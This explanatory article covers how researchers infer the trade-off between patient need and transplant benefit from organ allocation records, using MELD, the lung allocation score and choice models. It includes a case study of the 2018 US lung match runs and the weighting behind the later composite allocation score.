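# Inferring how an allocation system weighs patient benefit against need from its past choices

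## Need, benefit and what a record of choices can show

Organ allocation means deciding who receives a donated organ when more patients are waiting than there are organs. Transplant systems do this largely through written rules and formulas, and each decision leaves a record of which patient got the organ and which others on the same list did not. Researchers in economics, statistics and machine learning use these records to infer the priorities that would best account for the decisions. A central question is how much a system favours the patient who will die soonest without the organ over the patient who would gain the most life from it. The same reasoning applies to other scarce goods, such as cash grants for poor households.

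About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any given time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Kwong, Lake and colleagues counted 24,376 adults who were on the liver waiting list at some point in 2024. Of the 15,246 who left it that year, 68.0% received a liver from a deceased donor, while 6.3% died and 6.1% became too sick for surgery. Those who died or became too sick numbered roughly 1,900. When a donor organ becomes available, a national computer system ranks the candidates for it in a list called a match run, and hospitals receive offers for their patients in that order.

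Sandhu and Goldberg (2025), in *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation*, name utility (getting the most from each organ), equity (fair access) and priority for the sickest as the core principles of organ allocation, and hold that none outranks the others. These principles can conflict because the sickest patient may not live as long after surgery as a healthier patient on the same list. The US transplant rule, in eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, requires rankings that run "from most to least medically urgent" and policies that seek the best use of donated organs and avoid futile transplants. It does not specify how much of one aim may be given up for the other.

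### Measuring need and benefit

Need is how badly a patient would fare without the resource. For organs, the usual measure is expected survival without a transplant, so fewer days mean greater need. Benefit is what the patient gains from the resource: expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without it. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, used these two quantities, both in days, to study US liver allocation. If a patient would live 60 days without a liver and 1,000 days with one, need is measured as 60 days and benefit as 940 days. Both figures are forecasts from statistical models, and nobody observes both outcomes in the same patient.

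Early US liver allocation ranked need by where patients were cared for, with those in intensive care first, then other hospital patients, then those at home. Sandhu and Goldberg recount that some centres responded by setting up intensive care units solely to get organs faster. Patients also gained priority the longer they were on the list, so some doctors listed them too early. Waiting time turned out not to be associated with the risk of dying on the list, and in 2002 the US network dropped it as a major factor.

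The replacement was the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score that runs from 6 to 40 and estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days while waiting. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, sets out the current version, MELD 3.0. It took effect in July 2023:

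MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)

Bilirubin, albumin and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) mostly reflect liver function, and creatinine reflects kidney function. Each input has limits. For example, a creatinine below 1.0 counts as 1.0, and one above 3.0 counts as 3.0. A man with bilirubin of 4, sodium of 132, INR of 1.8, creatinine of 1.5 and albumin of 3.0 scores about 25. Women get 1.33 extra points because creatinine tends to make their kidneys look healthier than they are.

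Every term in the MELD formula describes how ill the patient is now, so the score ranks patients by need and not by expected benefit. A patient with a score of 35 ranks above one with 25, whether the new liver would add one year of life or fifteen. Blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time also affect a candidate's place on the match run, and the most urgent cases have a separate status above the scores. MELD estimates risk over only 90 days, and two patients with the same 90-day risk can have quite different life expectancies beyond that. A researcher who measures need in days of survival is therefore not measuring exactly what the US system ranks by.

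Benefit is harder to define. The survey *Benefit in liver transplantation* notes that several definitions compete and that no accurate quantitative measure exists, which limits the use of benefit in allocation. Some writers use the word to mean survival after the transplant, without subtracting how long the patient would have lived without one. The review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes how US kidney allocation uses a measure of this kind, the Estimated Post Transplant Survival score, to direct the best fifth of donor kidneys towards recipients with long expected survival. Such a measure can rank patients in the opposite order to the survival they gain from the transplant. For example, someone who would live 100 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one gains 1,400 days, while someone who would live 2,000 days without one and 2,500 with one survives longer after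 the transplant but gains only 500.

In *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues (2023) estimated the years of life that US recipients gained from a transplant over the five years after surgery. Among patients without liver cancer, the average gain was 0.46 years at MELD scores of 10 to 13, 2.20 years at 22 to 25 and 3.38 years at 35 to 40. Those with scores below 10 did slightly worse than if they had kept waiting. On this measure, the neediest patients usually gain the most. Part of that pattern comes from the five-year window, because a patient who would survive four of those years anyway can gain at most one, however long the new liver lasts. The cohort also included only patients whom surgeons had judged fit enough for the operation. When one patient has both the greater need and the greater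 benefit, choosing that patient is compatible with any positive weight on either criterion. Only choices between a patient with greater need and one with greater benefit provide information about the balance between the two criteria.

### Reading a choice as an inequality

In a hypothetical example, an allocation system has two livers and four patients. The first liver could go to A or B, and the system gives it to A. The second could go to C or D, and the system gives it to C.

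| Patient | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Benefit in days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1,000 | 940 | chosen over B |
| B | 400 | 2,400 | 2,000 | passed over |
| C | 100 | 1,300 | 1,200 | chosen over D |
| D | 50 | 650 | 600 | passed over |

Suppose the system ranks patients by an additive score, which multiplies each criterion by a weight and sums the results. Write *n* for the weight on a day of need and *b* for the weight on a day of benefit. Because greater need means shorter survival, days without a transplant enter with a minus sign:

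score = *b* × (days gained) − *n* × (days without a transplant)

A would die 340 days sooner than B without the liver, and B would gain 1,060 days more than A from having it. Since A came first, A's greater need must have outweighed B's greater benefit, so 340*n* > 1,060*b*. The ratio *n*/*b* is therefore greater than 1,060/340, or about 3.1, which means a day of need counted for more than 3.1 days of benefit.

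The second choice sets an upper limit on the ratio *n*/*b*. D would die 50 days sooner than C, but C would gain 600 days more, and C got the liver. So 600*b* > 50*n*, and a day of need counted for less than 12 days of benefit. The ratio is the exchange rate, the number of days of benefit that offset one day of need, and the two choices place it between 3.1 and 12. Real match runs list far more than two patients. A patient who receives a liver ahead of 200 others supplies 200 such inequalities, though many will be too loose to narrow the range and many will repeat each other.

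The exchange rate depends on how the analyst defines the criteria. Days without a transplant count twice in the score, once as need and again within benefit, because a shorter life without the organ means a larger gain. If the analyst replaces benefit with plain survival after the transplant, the same two choices give a range from 4.1 to 13. The rate shifts by exactly one unit because the second criterion no longer rewards a short life without the organ. Exchange rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies define the criteria the same way.

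### Thresholds in place of weights

Under an additive score, enough benefit can always make up for any difference in need, which some people find objectionable. A lexicographic order prevents this. A strict version would always put the patient with fewer days left first and use benefit only to break exact ties, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of words only when the first letters match. Exact ties in estimated survival almost never occur, so a practical version includes a threshold. If the difference in need exceeds the threshold, the needier patient gets the organ. Otherwise, the organ goes to the patient who would benefit more.

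With a threshold of 100 days, A comes before B because their needs differ by 340 days, and B's extra 1,060 days of benefit are not considered. C and D differ in need by only 50 days, which is below the threshold, so C comes first because of its larger benefit. Both outcomes match the record, as they would with any threshold from 50 days up to just under 340. The additive score with a rate of 5, for example, also reproduces both choices. These two choices therefore can't distinguish between the two priority structures, although the structures express very different attitudes to a dying patient.

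A well-chosen further case would distinguish the lexicographic rule from the additive score. Suppose patient E would live 40 days without a transplant and gain 500 days from one, while patient F would live 80 days and gain 510. Their needs differ by 40 days, which is under every threshold that fits the record, so the lexicographic rule picks F, who gains ten more days. The additive score picks E, because the 40-day difference in need counts for at least 124 days of benefit, far more than F's ten-day advantage. Whether a real record contains such a pair is partly luck, and some differences between priority structures cannot be detected from any record of choices, however long.

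Threshold rules, unlike additive scores, can produce circular preferences. Suppose the threshold is 60 days and three patients would live 100, 140 and 180 days without a transplant and gain 500, 600 and 700 days, respectively, from one. The rule ranks the 140-day patient above the 100-day patient, and the 180-day patient above the 140-day patient, because each gap in need is only 40 days and the higher-ranked patient would benefit more. But it ranks the 100-day patient above the 180-day patient, because their 80-day gap in need exceeds the threshold. An additive score avoids such circles because it ranks patients by a single number. A system that used a threshold rule on a full waiting list would need a further instruction for breaking them.

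Many other structures lie between weights and thresholds. Dancs, Saner and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation*, calculated utility by multiplying one-year survival after a transplant by the risk of dying within three months on the list. A patient with a 50% risk of dying and a 70% chance of surviving the year scores 0.35, while a patient with a 20% risk and a 95% chance scores 0.19. The logarithm of this product is a sum with equal weights, so a researcher could recover the rule as an additive score only if they thought to try logarithms.

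### When choices are inconsistent

Using these inequalities means assuming that the same rule produced every choice without error. But a hospital may accept a liver for one patient and decline a similar liver for a similar patient the next week, and even one such contradiction can mean that no exchange rate satisfies every inequality. The usual remedy is the logistic choice model, which Hüyük and colleagues trace to the economist Daniel McFadden's work in 1973. In this model, each choice is partly random, and the option that scores higher is more likely to be chosen.

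The score now goes by the name of a reward function, *r*. Economists would call it a utility function. For any two patients x and y, the model takes the difference between their rewards and converts it into a probability:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(x) − r(y))))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing x is one half. It rises smoothly towards one as x's reward increasingly exceeds the other. The number α sets how strongly choices depend on the rewards. When α is zero, both options are equally likely whatever their rewards, and as α grows very large, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches one.

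One can compare two sets of weights by how probable each makes the record. With α at 1, *b* = 0.002 and *n* = 0.01, the exchange rate is 5. A's reward exceeds B's by 1.28, so the choice of A has a probability of 0.78. C's exceeds D's by 0.7, for a probability of 0.67. If the two choices are independent, the probability of seeing both, called the likelihood of the weights, is the product, about 0.52. Lowering *n* to 0.004 reduces the exchange rate to 2. B's reward then exceeds A's, and the probability of the actual choice, A, falls to 0.32. C's probability rises to 0.73, but the likelihood drops to 0.23, so a rate of 5 fits the record better than a rate of 2. When the same comparison recurs *N* times and x wins *k* of them, the corresponding factor is the binomial probability of *k* wins in *N* tries. Estimation means finding the weights that maximise the whole product.

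Doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling α, so analysts cannot use the data alone to separate the size of the weights from the consistency of the chooser. They usually fix α at 1 and read the priorities from the ratio of the weights. With only the two clean choices above, every rate between 3.1 and 12 can bring the likelihood arbitrarily close to one if the weights are scaled up, so no single rate fits best. A little inconsistency helps, because occasional reversals show where the chooser finds the decision close, and so where the balance between need and benefit lies.

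The randomness can represent different things. Hüyük and colleagues mention a decision-maker who is not fully consistent and a population of decision-makers who disagree. In transplantation, it also includes the effects of any factors the analyst left out. If distance from the donor hospital decided some of the choices and the model contains only need and benefit, the effect of distance appears as noise. If sicker patients also tend to live closer to donor hospitals, part of that effect will appear as a larger weight on need.

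### Neighbouring methods

Fitting a reward function to comparisons like these is preference learning. Inverse optimization is the broader idea of starting from a decision and looking for the objective that would make it the best one available. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) defines the "inverse-feasible set" as all the parameter values under which the observed decision is optimal. For the four patients and an additive score, that set is the range of exchange rates from 3.1 to 12. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats identifiability, meaning whether data could ever single out one objective, as the central difficulty, since "many objectives can rationalize the same behavior". Revealed preference theory in economics starts with an earlier question, which *Efficient Inverse Multiagent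 Learning* (2025) describes as whether a consumer's purchases at given prices are consistent with maximising any payoff at all. A circular record of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would fail an equivalent test for a single, error-free reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make an agent's behaviour optimal, or nearly optimal, when each action affects the situations that follow. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) restated it as a problem of eliciting preferences in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. Their Bayesian version produces a probability distribution over possible preferences, and in their experiments it recovered preferences accurately even from agents who pursued them badly. Inverse reinforcement learning overlaps with preference learning, since some methods infer a reward function from an expert's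 comparisons between whole courses of action.

The timing of organ arrivals affects what a choice can show about the weight given to need. Suppose that A has 60 days to live without a transplant, B has 400, and another suitable liver will arrive on day 100. If A gets the first liver, B can have the second and both live, but if B gets the first, A dies before the second arrives. Someone who cared only about the total number of days lived, and gave need no weight of its own, would therefore choose A. Viewed in isolation, that choice appears to show that a day of need is worth more than 3.1 days of benefit, when in fact A was chosen because B could wait. Studies that break match runs into separate pairs treat each choice as an isolated comparison, usually because accounting for later organs requires a model of which ones will arrive and when.

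### Revealed, stated and intended

Revealed priorities are those that best explain the recorded choices under a given model. They describe a pattern in those choices, whether or not anyone holds them. Stated priorities are those that people or institutions express in surveys, policies or formulas. Intended values are what the people responsible for a policy meant it to achieve, which may differ from its wording and its results.

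Liver cancer in the United States is an example of all three. MELD underestimates the danger to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of the disease, because they often have fairly good liver function but still die sooner on the list than other patients with the same score. The intention was to make up for that underestimate, and the stated policy was to give these patients exception points, which lifted them above their laboratory scores. Goudsmit and colleagues found that, between 2010 and 2019, the median MELD score at transplant was 12 for patients whose tumours met the standard size limits and 25 for patients without cancer. The average gain over five years was 1.19 years for the cancer patients and 2.30 years for the others. A model fitted to those transplants would therefore show a strong priority for cancer patients that neither their need nor their benefit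 could fully explain. Goudsmit and colleagues describe the excess as unintended. The OPTN has since acted to reduce it, and Sandhu and Goldberg report that cancer patients must now wait six months before the points apply.

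## US lungs in 2018: recovering weights from a rule that was already known

In 2018, a computer ranked the candidates for every donated lung in the US by following a published rule. Researchers can therefore check the priorities they infer from those rankings against the rule itself, which is rarely possible in such studies because the chooser's true priorities are unknown. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted additive scores to all of that year's match runs except those for reallocated lungs. The OPTN planned to replace the rule with a points system, which took effect in March 2023 (OPTN, 2024), and the team wanted to know how well points could approximate the existing rule and how much each criterion counted under it.

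### The published rule

Lungs from an adult donor were allocated first by distance from the donor hospital. *Modifications to the Distribution of Deceased Donor Lungs* (Callahan and Uccellini, 2018) sets out six zones around that hospital. Zone A includes every transplant hospital within 250 nautical miles (NM), or about 290 ordinary miles. Zone B runs from there to 500 NM, C to 1,000, D to 1,500 and E to 2,500, and F covers everything beyond.

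Each of the six zones has six classes, making 36 in all, and everyone in one class ranks above everyone in the next. Within a zone, the first class is for candidates aged 12 or over with the same blood type as the donor, and the second is for those aged 12 or over with a different but compatible type. The other four classes are for children under 12, split by urgency and blood type.

Within a class, candidates aged 12 or over rank from highest to lowest by lung allocation score (LAS), a number from 0 to 100 that combines a patient's forecast survival with and without a transplant. Waiting time breaks ties. The LAS therefore only affects the order of candidates in the same zone, age group and blood type class, which makes the rule a lexicographic order. If one adult is 249 nautical miles away and another is 251, the second ranks lower whatever their scores.

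The 250 NM circle was weeks old when 2018 began. Before it, lungs went first to candidates in the donor's local service area, and these areas varied widely in size and population. The US health department received a formal complaint about this on November 16, 2017, and the OPTN's executive committee adopted the circle eight days later. The committee considered 500 NM but thought such a large change too risky without modelling its effects. If distance carries a large weight in the 2018 rankings, that is partly because the committee chose this boundary quickly, even though it wanted geography to have less influence on who received offers.

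### Fitting a score to the rankings

The adult data came from 6,466 match runs for 5,913 donors, with an average of 402 candidates on each list. That makes 2,602,794 ranked candidates, counting people once for every list they appeared on. A list of 402 people contains 80,601 pairs, so the data contained more than 500 million inequalities like those in the four-patient example. The computer produced these rankings before any hospital had accepted or declined an offer, so surgeons' judgements about particular organs did not affect the results.

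Stewart and colleagues used a rank-ordered logit, which extends the logistic choice model from pairs to whole lists. The manual for the statistics program Stata credits it to a 1981 paper by Beggs, Cardell and Hausman, and notes that it also goes by the names Plackett–Luce model and exploded logit. Betancourt (2025), in *The Exploded Logit Model*, explains it as a series of choices. The model picks the first-ranked candidate from everyone on the list, then the second from everyone left, and so on. If *v* is a candidate's score, the probability that candidate *k* comes next is:

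P(*k* comes next) = e^(*v*ₖ) / (sum of e^(*v*) over everyone not yet ranked)

Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0. The candidate scoring 2 ranks first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. The candidate scoring 1 then beats the one scoring 0 with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73, so the whole order has probability 0.49. With two candidates, the formula is the same as the logistic choice model with α set to 1.

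For adult donors, the fitted score was:

score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance in NM ± 1.008 for blood type − 1.601 if under 12

The blood type term is positive for an identical match and negative otherwise. The method recovered the sign implied by the rule for all four weights. For donors under 18, the rule gives children and adolescents priority over adults, and in a separate model of 534 match runs the weight on being under 12 changed from negative to positive (+1.946).

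The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret, because they imply trade-offs that the rule doesn't contain. Twenty-five LAS points add 1 to the score, as does being 143 NM closer. An identical blood type counts as much as being 288 NM closer, or as about 50 LAS points.

### Where the score departs from the rule

Stewart and colleagues illustrate the difference with two adults who both have the donor's blood type. The first is 200 NM away with an LAS of 50, and the second is 251 NM away with an LAS of 90. Their scores are:

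first: 0.040 × 50 − 0.007 × 200 + 1.008 = 1.608

second: 0.040 × 90 − 0.007 × 251 + 1.008 = 2.851

The score ranks the second candidate above the first, but the rule does the opposite because the second candidate is one mile outside zone A. The fitted model gives the second candidate a 78% chance of ranking above the first, although this is impossible under the rule.

The score can also err the other way, by counting distance where the rule does not. Take two adults in zone A with the donor's blood type, one 50 NM away with an LAS of 45 and the other 200 NM away with an LAS of 70. The nearer one scores 2.458 and the farther one 2.408. But both are in the same zone, so the rule ranks the farther one first for having the higher LAS.

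No weights could fix both kinds of error. Within zone A, a candidate at 249 NM with an LAS of 40.1 ranks above one at 1 NM with an LAS of 40.0, if they are alike in age and blood type. For an additive score to agree, a tenth of an LAS point must outweigh 248 NM, so one point must be worth more than 2,480 NM. But a candidate at 249 NM with an LAS of 30 also ranks above one at 251 NM with an LAS of 90. For the score to agree with that ranking, 2 NM must outweigh 60 points, so one point must be worth less than 0.04 NM. The fitted rate of 5.7 NM per point meets neither condition.

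Data from more match runs would make the estimates of the best-fitting weights more precise, but the same contradictions would remain. The computer made no random errors, so what the model treated as noise was almost entirely the mismatch between the score and the rule. The finite weights are also a sign of that mismatch, because weights that reproduced every ranking could have grown without limit, as in the four-patient example.

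An additive score can reproduce the rule if it counts zones instead of miles. For candidates aged 12 or over, one such score is the LAS plus 101 points for an identical blood type and 203 points for each zone closer than zone F. The first candidate in the example above then has 1,166 points and the second 1,003, which is the correct order. Being one zone closer is worth more points than the whole LAS scale, so no patient could be ill enough to make up the difference. A bonus of 300 or 3,000 points per zone would produce the same ranking, so the rankings can show that the weight on a zone exceeds some minimum but not how large it is.

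Stewart and colleagues call their linear distance term an intentional oversimplification of the rule, which suited their aim of designing a smooth points system. They describe the weight of −0.007 as a blend of zero importance within zones and infinite importance between them. The blend depends on where the patients are. If more candidates had registered at hospitals in the same zone, the lists would have contained more pairs for which distance did not matter, and the fitted weight would probably have been closer to zero under the same rule. The exchange rate of 25 points to 143 NM therefore reflects both the rule and the 2018 waiting list.

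### How much a correlation of 0.80 shows

Stewart and colleagues measured the fit by comparing the score's rankings with the real ones on 2,359 of the adult match runs. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.803, which means the rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs. On a list of 402 candidates, the other 10% is nearly 8,000 pairs. The worst match run had a tau of 0.273.

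Distance alone could produce an average tau of 0.80. If a list's candidates are spread evenly over five zones, about four-fifths of the pairs are in different zones, and sorting by distance orders all of those pairs correctly. If distance is unrelated to rank within a zone, about half of the remaining pairs are ordered correctly by chance and half incorrectly. These cancel out, leaving a tau of about 0.8. The reported fit is therefore weak evidence that the weights on LAS and blood type are right.

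Stewart and colleagues picked four candidates from one real match run to illustrate notable differences, and these four show examples of the reversals. The run had 873 candidates and a tau of 0.808, the median. Three of the four have blood type O and can only receive lungs from a type O donor, so the donor must have been type O and compatible with the fourth candidate, who has type A.

| Candidate | LAS | Distance (NM) | Blood type | Order under the rule | Fitted score | Order under the score |
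|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 36 | 201.1 | O | 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| X | 32 | 222.9 | A | 2 | −1.29 | 4 |
| Y | 86 | 275.7 | O | 3 | 2.52 | 1 |
| Z | 74 | 528.6 | O | 4 | 0.27 | 3 |

The score moves Y, who has an LAS of 86, from third to first. It also ranks Z above X, although Z is two zones further out. These changes reverse three of the six pairs, so tau for these four people is zero.

Reversals matter most near the top of a list. Lehman and Carrico (2019), in *Monitoring of the Lung Allocation Change, 1 Year Report*, found that the candidate who accepted a donor's lungs was typically sixth on the match run, and that 90% of acceptances came within the first 60 places. Kendall's tau gives a swap between places 300 and 301 the same weight as a swap between first and second. A more useful test would be how often the score and the rule agree on the first few candidates.

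### Whether proximity matters most

Stewart and colleagues concluded that proximity was the most important criterion. They measured each criterion's importance by multiplying its weight by the gap between the best and worst values in the data. This gave 3.849 for the LAS, which went up to 96.23, and 30.907 for distance, which went up to 4,415 NM, roughly the distance from Boston to Honolulu. Miller (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a proposal from the OPTN's lung committee, converted these figures to percentages: 81% for proximity, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. Miller then described the current weight on proximity as more than 80%.

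Few lungs travel close to 4,415 NM. Lehman and Carrico found a median distance of 166 NM in the rule's first year, which nearly coincided with 2018. About 77% of the 2,499 transplants were within 250 NM of the donor hospital, and only 192 were more than 500 NM away. Goff and Wilk (2020), in *Monitoring of the Lung Allocation Change, 2 Year Report*, put the longest trip in two years at 4,137 NM. If the importance of distance is measured over the full range, a handful of extreme cases determine it for everyone.

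The same weights give quite different results over narrower ranges. The second row below keeps the full range of LAS but limits distance to zone A. The third limits LAS to 35–70 and distance to 50–350 NM, the middle of each distribution among first-year recipients. About three-fifths of those recipients had an LAS in that range, and a similar share of the lungs travelled a distance in that range.

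| Range | Proximity | LAS | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range in the data | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 0 to 250 NM, full range of LAS | 19% | 42% | 22% | 17% |
| 50 to 350 NM, LAS 35 to 70 | 30% | 20% | 28% | 22% |

Proximity drops to third place in zone A. In the last row it narrowly leads again, and LAS comes last. The age figures apply to a rare comparison, since only 12 children under 12 received lungs that year. With the full range of LAS, proximity ranks above LAS once the range of distances exceeds 550 NM.

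No single range is correct. The full range suits questions about the order of a whole national list, where many candidates are thousands of miles away. The distances of actual recipients seem more relevant to who receives the lungs, but they are partly a result of the rule. Lungs mostly stay within 250 NM because the rule ranks candidates within that distance first. Under a rule that ignored distance, lungs would travel further and recipients' distances would vary more.

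The published rule shows the role of proximity more clearly than any of the percentages. Proximity came first in that no other criterion could overcome a zone boundary. Among candidates in the same zone, it did not count at all, and age, blood type and LAS determined the order. The 81% figure wrongly suggests that distance dominated every comparison, including those among the zone A candidates who received most of the lungs.

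### Need and benefit inside the LAS

The fitted score has no separate weights for need and benefit. Both are inside the LAS, and OPTN's *Policy 10* (2015) gives the formula. Let W be the number of days a patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant, and T the number of days they can expect to live in the first year after one. Then:

LAS = 100 × (T − 2W + 730) / 1,095

The constants only stretch the result to a scale from 0 to 100, so the ranking depends on T − 2W. The formula has two descriptions, because:

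T − 2W = (T − W) − W

On the left, W counts twice as much as T. Stewart and colleagues describe the LAS this way and conclude that it puts more emphasis on preventing deaths on the waiting list than on survival after a transplant. On the right, the policy subtracts W from the benefit, T − W, with equal weight. Every patient gets the same score under both forms, so saying that need counts double against survival after a transplant describes the same policy as saying that need and benefit count equally, though the two descriptions may sound like different policies. In the earlier exchange rates, a day of need is worth one day of benefit or two days of survival after a transplant. The two rates differ by one unit, as in the four-patient example.

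Patients with different needs can have the same LAS. One patient can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and 250 with one, a benefit of 150 days. Another, whose need is less urgent, can expect 150 days without and 350 with, a benefit of 200. T − 2W is 50 for both, so each has an LAS of 71.2. The rank-ordered logit gets the same number for both patients, so its weight of 0.040 shows how LAS trades against distance and blood type, but not how need trades against benefit.

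The formula supplies that balance, so the fitted weights can be restated in days. Each day less that a patient would live without a transplant adds 0.18 points to the LAS, equivalent to about 1 NM in the fitted score. Each additional day of survival after a transplant adds about half as many points.

The two forecasts share many inputs. Under the 2015 formula, being on a ventilator in hospital multiplies a patient's modelled risk of death by about 5.3 on the waiting list and about 1.8 after a transplant. It therefore lowers both W and T. Need rises, but the effect on benefit depends on which forecast falls further.

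The forecasts also stop after one year. A patient who is certain to survive the year with or without a transplant has an LAS of 33.3. Any lower score means the patient is expected to live fewer days that year with a transplant than without one, so the measured benefit is negative. Lehman and Carrico's figures include 555 recipients with scores between 30 and 35, some of whom probably scored below 33.3. Their surgeons presumably expected gains in later years or a better quality of life, neither of which the LAS counts.

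To recover the balance between need and benefit from the match runs, an analyst would have to enter T and W as separate variables and compare candidates within the same class. Under the known rule, the weight on W should be twice the weight on T, with the opposite sign. An analysis that enters LAS as a single variable cannot check this. The model could have produced a similar weight on the score even if the OPTN had ranked patients by T − W, which counts benefit alone.

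## US lungs from 2019 to now: stated priorities beside revealed ones

The OPTN wanted the fitted weights of the old lung rule as a baseline for a new one. In December 2018, its board chose to move the allocation of every organ from fixed classes to a points system called continuous distribution. Lungs went first because the LAS already contained forecasts of survival with and without a transplant. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) explains that the OPTN would compare later versions of the points system with the fitted weights, and could fall back on those weights if the community could not agree on anything more ambitious. The OPTN then asked the community what the weights should be.

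### From paired comparisons to weights

It used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Few people can say directly what percentage of a score urgency deserves, so the AHP asks them to compare criteria two at a time. For each pair, the respondent picks the more important criterion and rates its advantage from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme). Each answer fills two cells of a matrix, because if urgency is 5 times as important as efficiency, then efficiency is 1/5 as important as urgency. A hypothetical respondent might give these answers:

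| | Urgency | Survival after transplant | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.15 | 58% |
| Survival after transplant | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 31% |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 11% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the means, 3.70, gives the weights. Saaty's original method instead takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. The two methods give the same result for three criteria but can differ slightly for more.

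The answers may not fit together. This respondent rated urgency twice as important as survival, and survival three times as important as efficiency, which implies a rating of 6 for urgency over efficiency. The actual answer was 5. Saaty's check uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of criteria, *n*, when the answers agree perfectly and exceeds it when they don't:

consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

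Here λ is 3.004 and the index is 0.002. Dividing the index by the average for random matrices of the same size, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. Saaty advised revisiting the answers when the ratio is above 0.1.

If the respondent had instead rated efficiency twice as important as urgency and left the other answers alone, the preferences would form a circle and the ratio would jump to 0.63. The method would still produce weights of 33% for urgency, 38% for survival and 29% for efficiency. These resemble the weights of someone who cares about all three almost equally, although this respondent never rated any pair as equal. Combining several people's answers can have a similar effect. Analysts usually take the geometric mean, so a 5 from one person and a 1/5 from another average to 1.

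### The 2020 exercise

The OPTN put its exercise online in the summer of 2020, and 196 people responded. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of respondents and patients 31%, with the patient group consisting mainly of transplant recipients and their relatives. The exercise had 15 questions comparing six attributes in pairs and one comparing two kinds of efficiency. The average participant finished in eight minutes, or about 30 seconds per question.

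Alcorn reports the results both for all respondents together and with six groups counted equally. Equal counting stops hospital staff from dominating the result, but it gives two-thirds of the weight to the four smallest groups, which supplied only a quarter of the respondents, about 49 people.

Those groups disagreed in places. Only transplant hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations (OPOs), which recover organs and place them with hospitals, ranked priority for prior living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. They also gave efficiency more weight than any other group did. Of the weight given to the two survival measures, the general public put 64% on survival after a transplant and 36% on urgency, while hospital professionals put 44% on survival after a transplant and 56% on urgency. Every group gave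 post-transplant survival more than the one-third share it has in the LAS. Opinions also varied widely within groups, which Alcorn notes is why many averages were moderate or equal.

The lung committee completed the same exercise. The table compares both sets of stated weights with the weights revealed by the old rule and with those in the composite allocation score (CAS), the points system that replaced the rule in March 2023.

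| Attribute | Old rule, revealed | Community, stated | Lung committee, stated | CAS, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Candidate age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Prior living donors | none | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Proximity or efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

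The committee's stated weights add up to only 91%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so at least one weight is probably wrong. Alcorn got the 7% and 3% in the first column by dividing the 10% weight on the LAS using the 2:1 ratio in the LAS formula, rather than estimating them from the match runs.

In two rows, the columns use the same name for different things. For lungs from adult donors, the old rule's 4% for age counted against children under 12, whereas the later columns show priority for candidates under 18. The old 5% for biology favored candidates with the same blood type as the donor, while the CAS gives biology points to candidates who are hard to match because of their blood type, antibodies or height.

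### How the committee chose the weights

In a briefing for the OPTN's board, Miller gives reasons for each weight. The 20% weight for children followed the community's answers, and simulations showed little further gain in children's access above that level. The community gave prior living donors about twice the 5% weight the committee adopted. The committee reasoned that these candidates are extremely rare and that a higher weight would take points from something else.

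For blood type, the committee relied mainly on simulations, which suggested that a weight of about 5% would best even out the differences between types. A weight above 10% would overcompensate, they suggested, leaving candidates with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. Miller also cites the old rule's 5% in support, but that figure measured the advantage of an identical match, so the two numbers agree only by coincidence.

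Accounts of the process conflict. Miller says that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each survival measure and about 40% for biology, while Alcorn gives 18% and 19% for the survival measures and 18% for biology. Alcorn's figures are more likely to be right because they come from the report on the community exercise itself. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) write in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that the weights for biology and patient access came from "revealed preference analyses". That can't be literally true, because the analysis of the old rule had no data on antibodies, height or living donation. They probably mean the community exercise.

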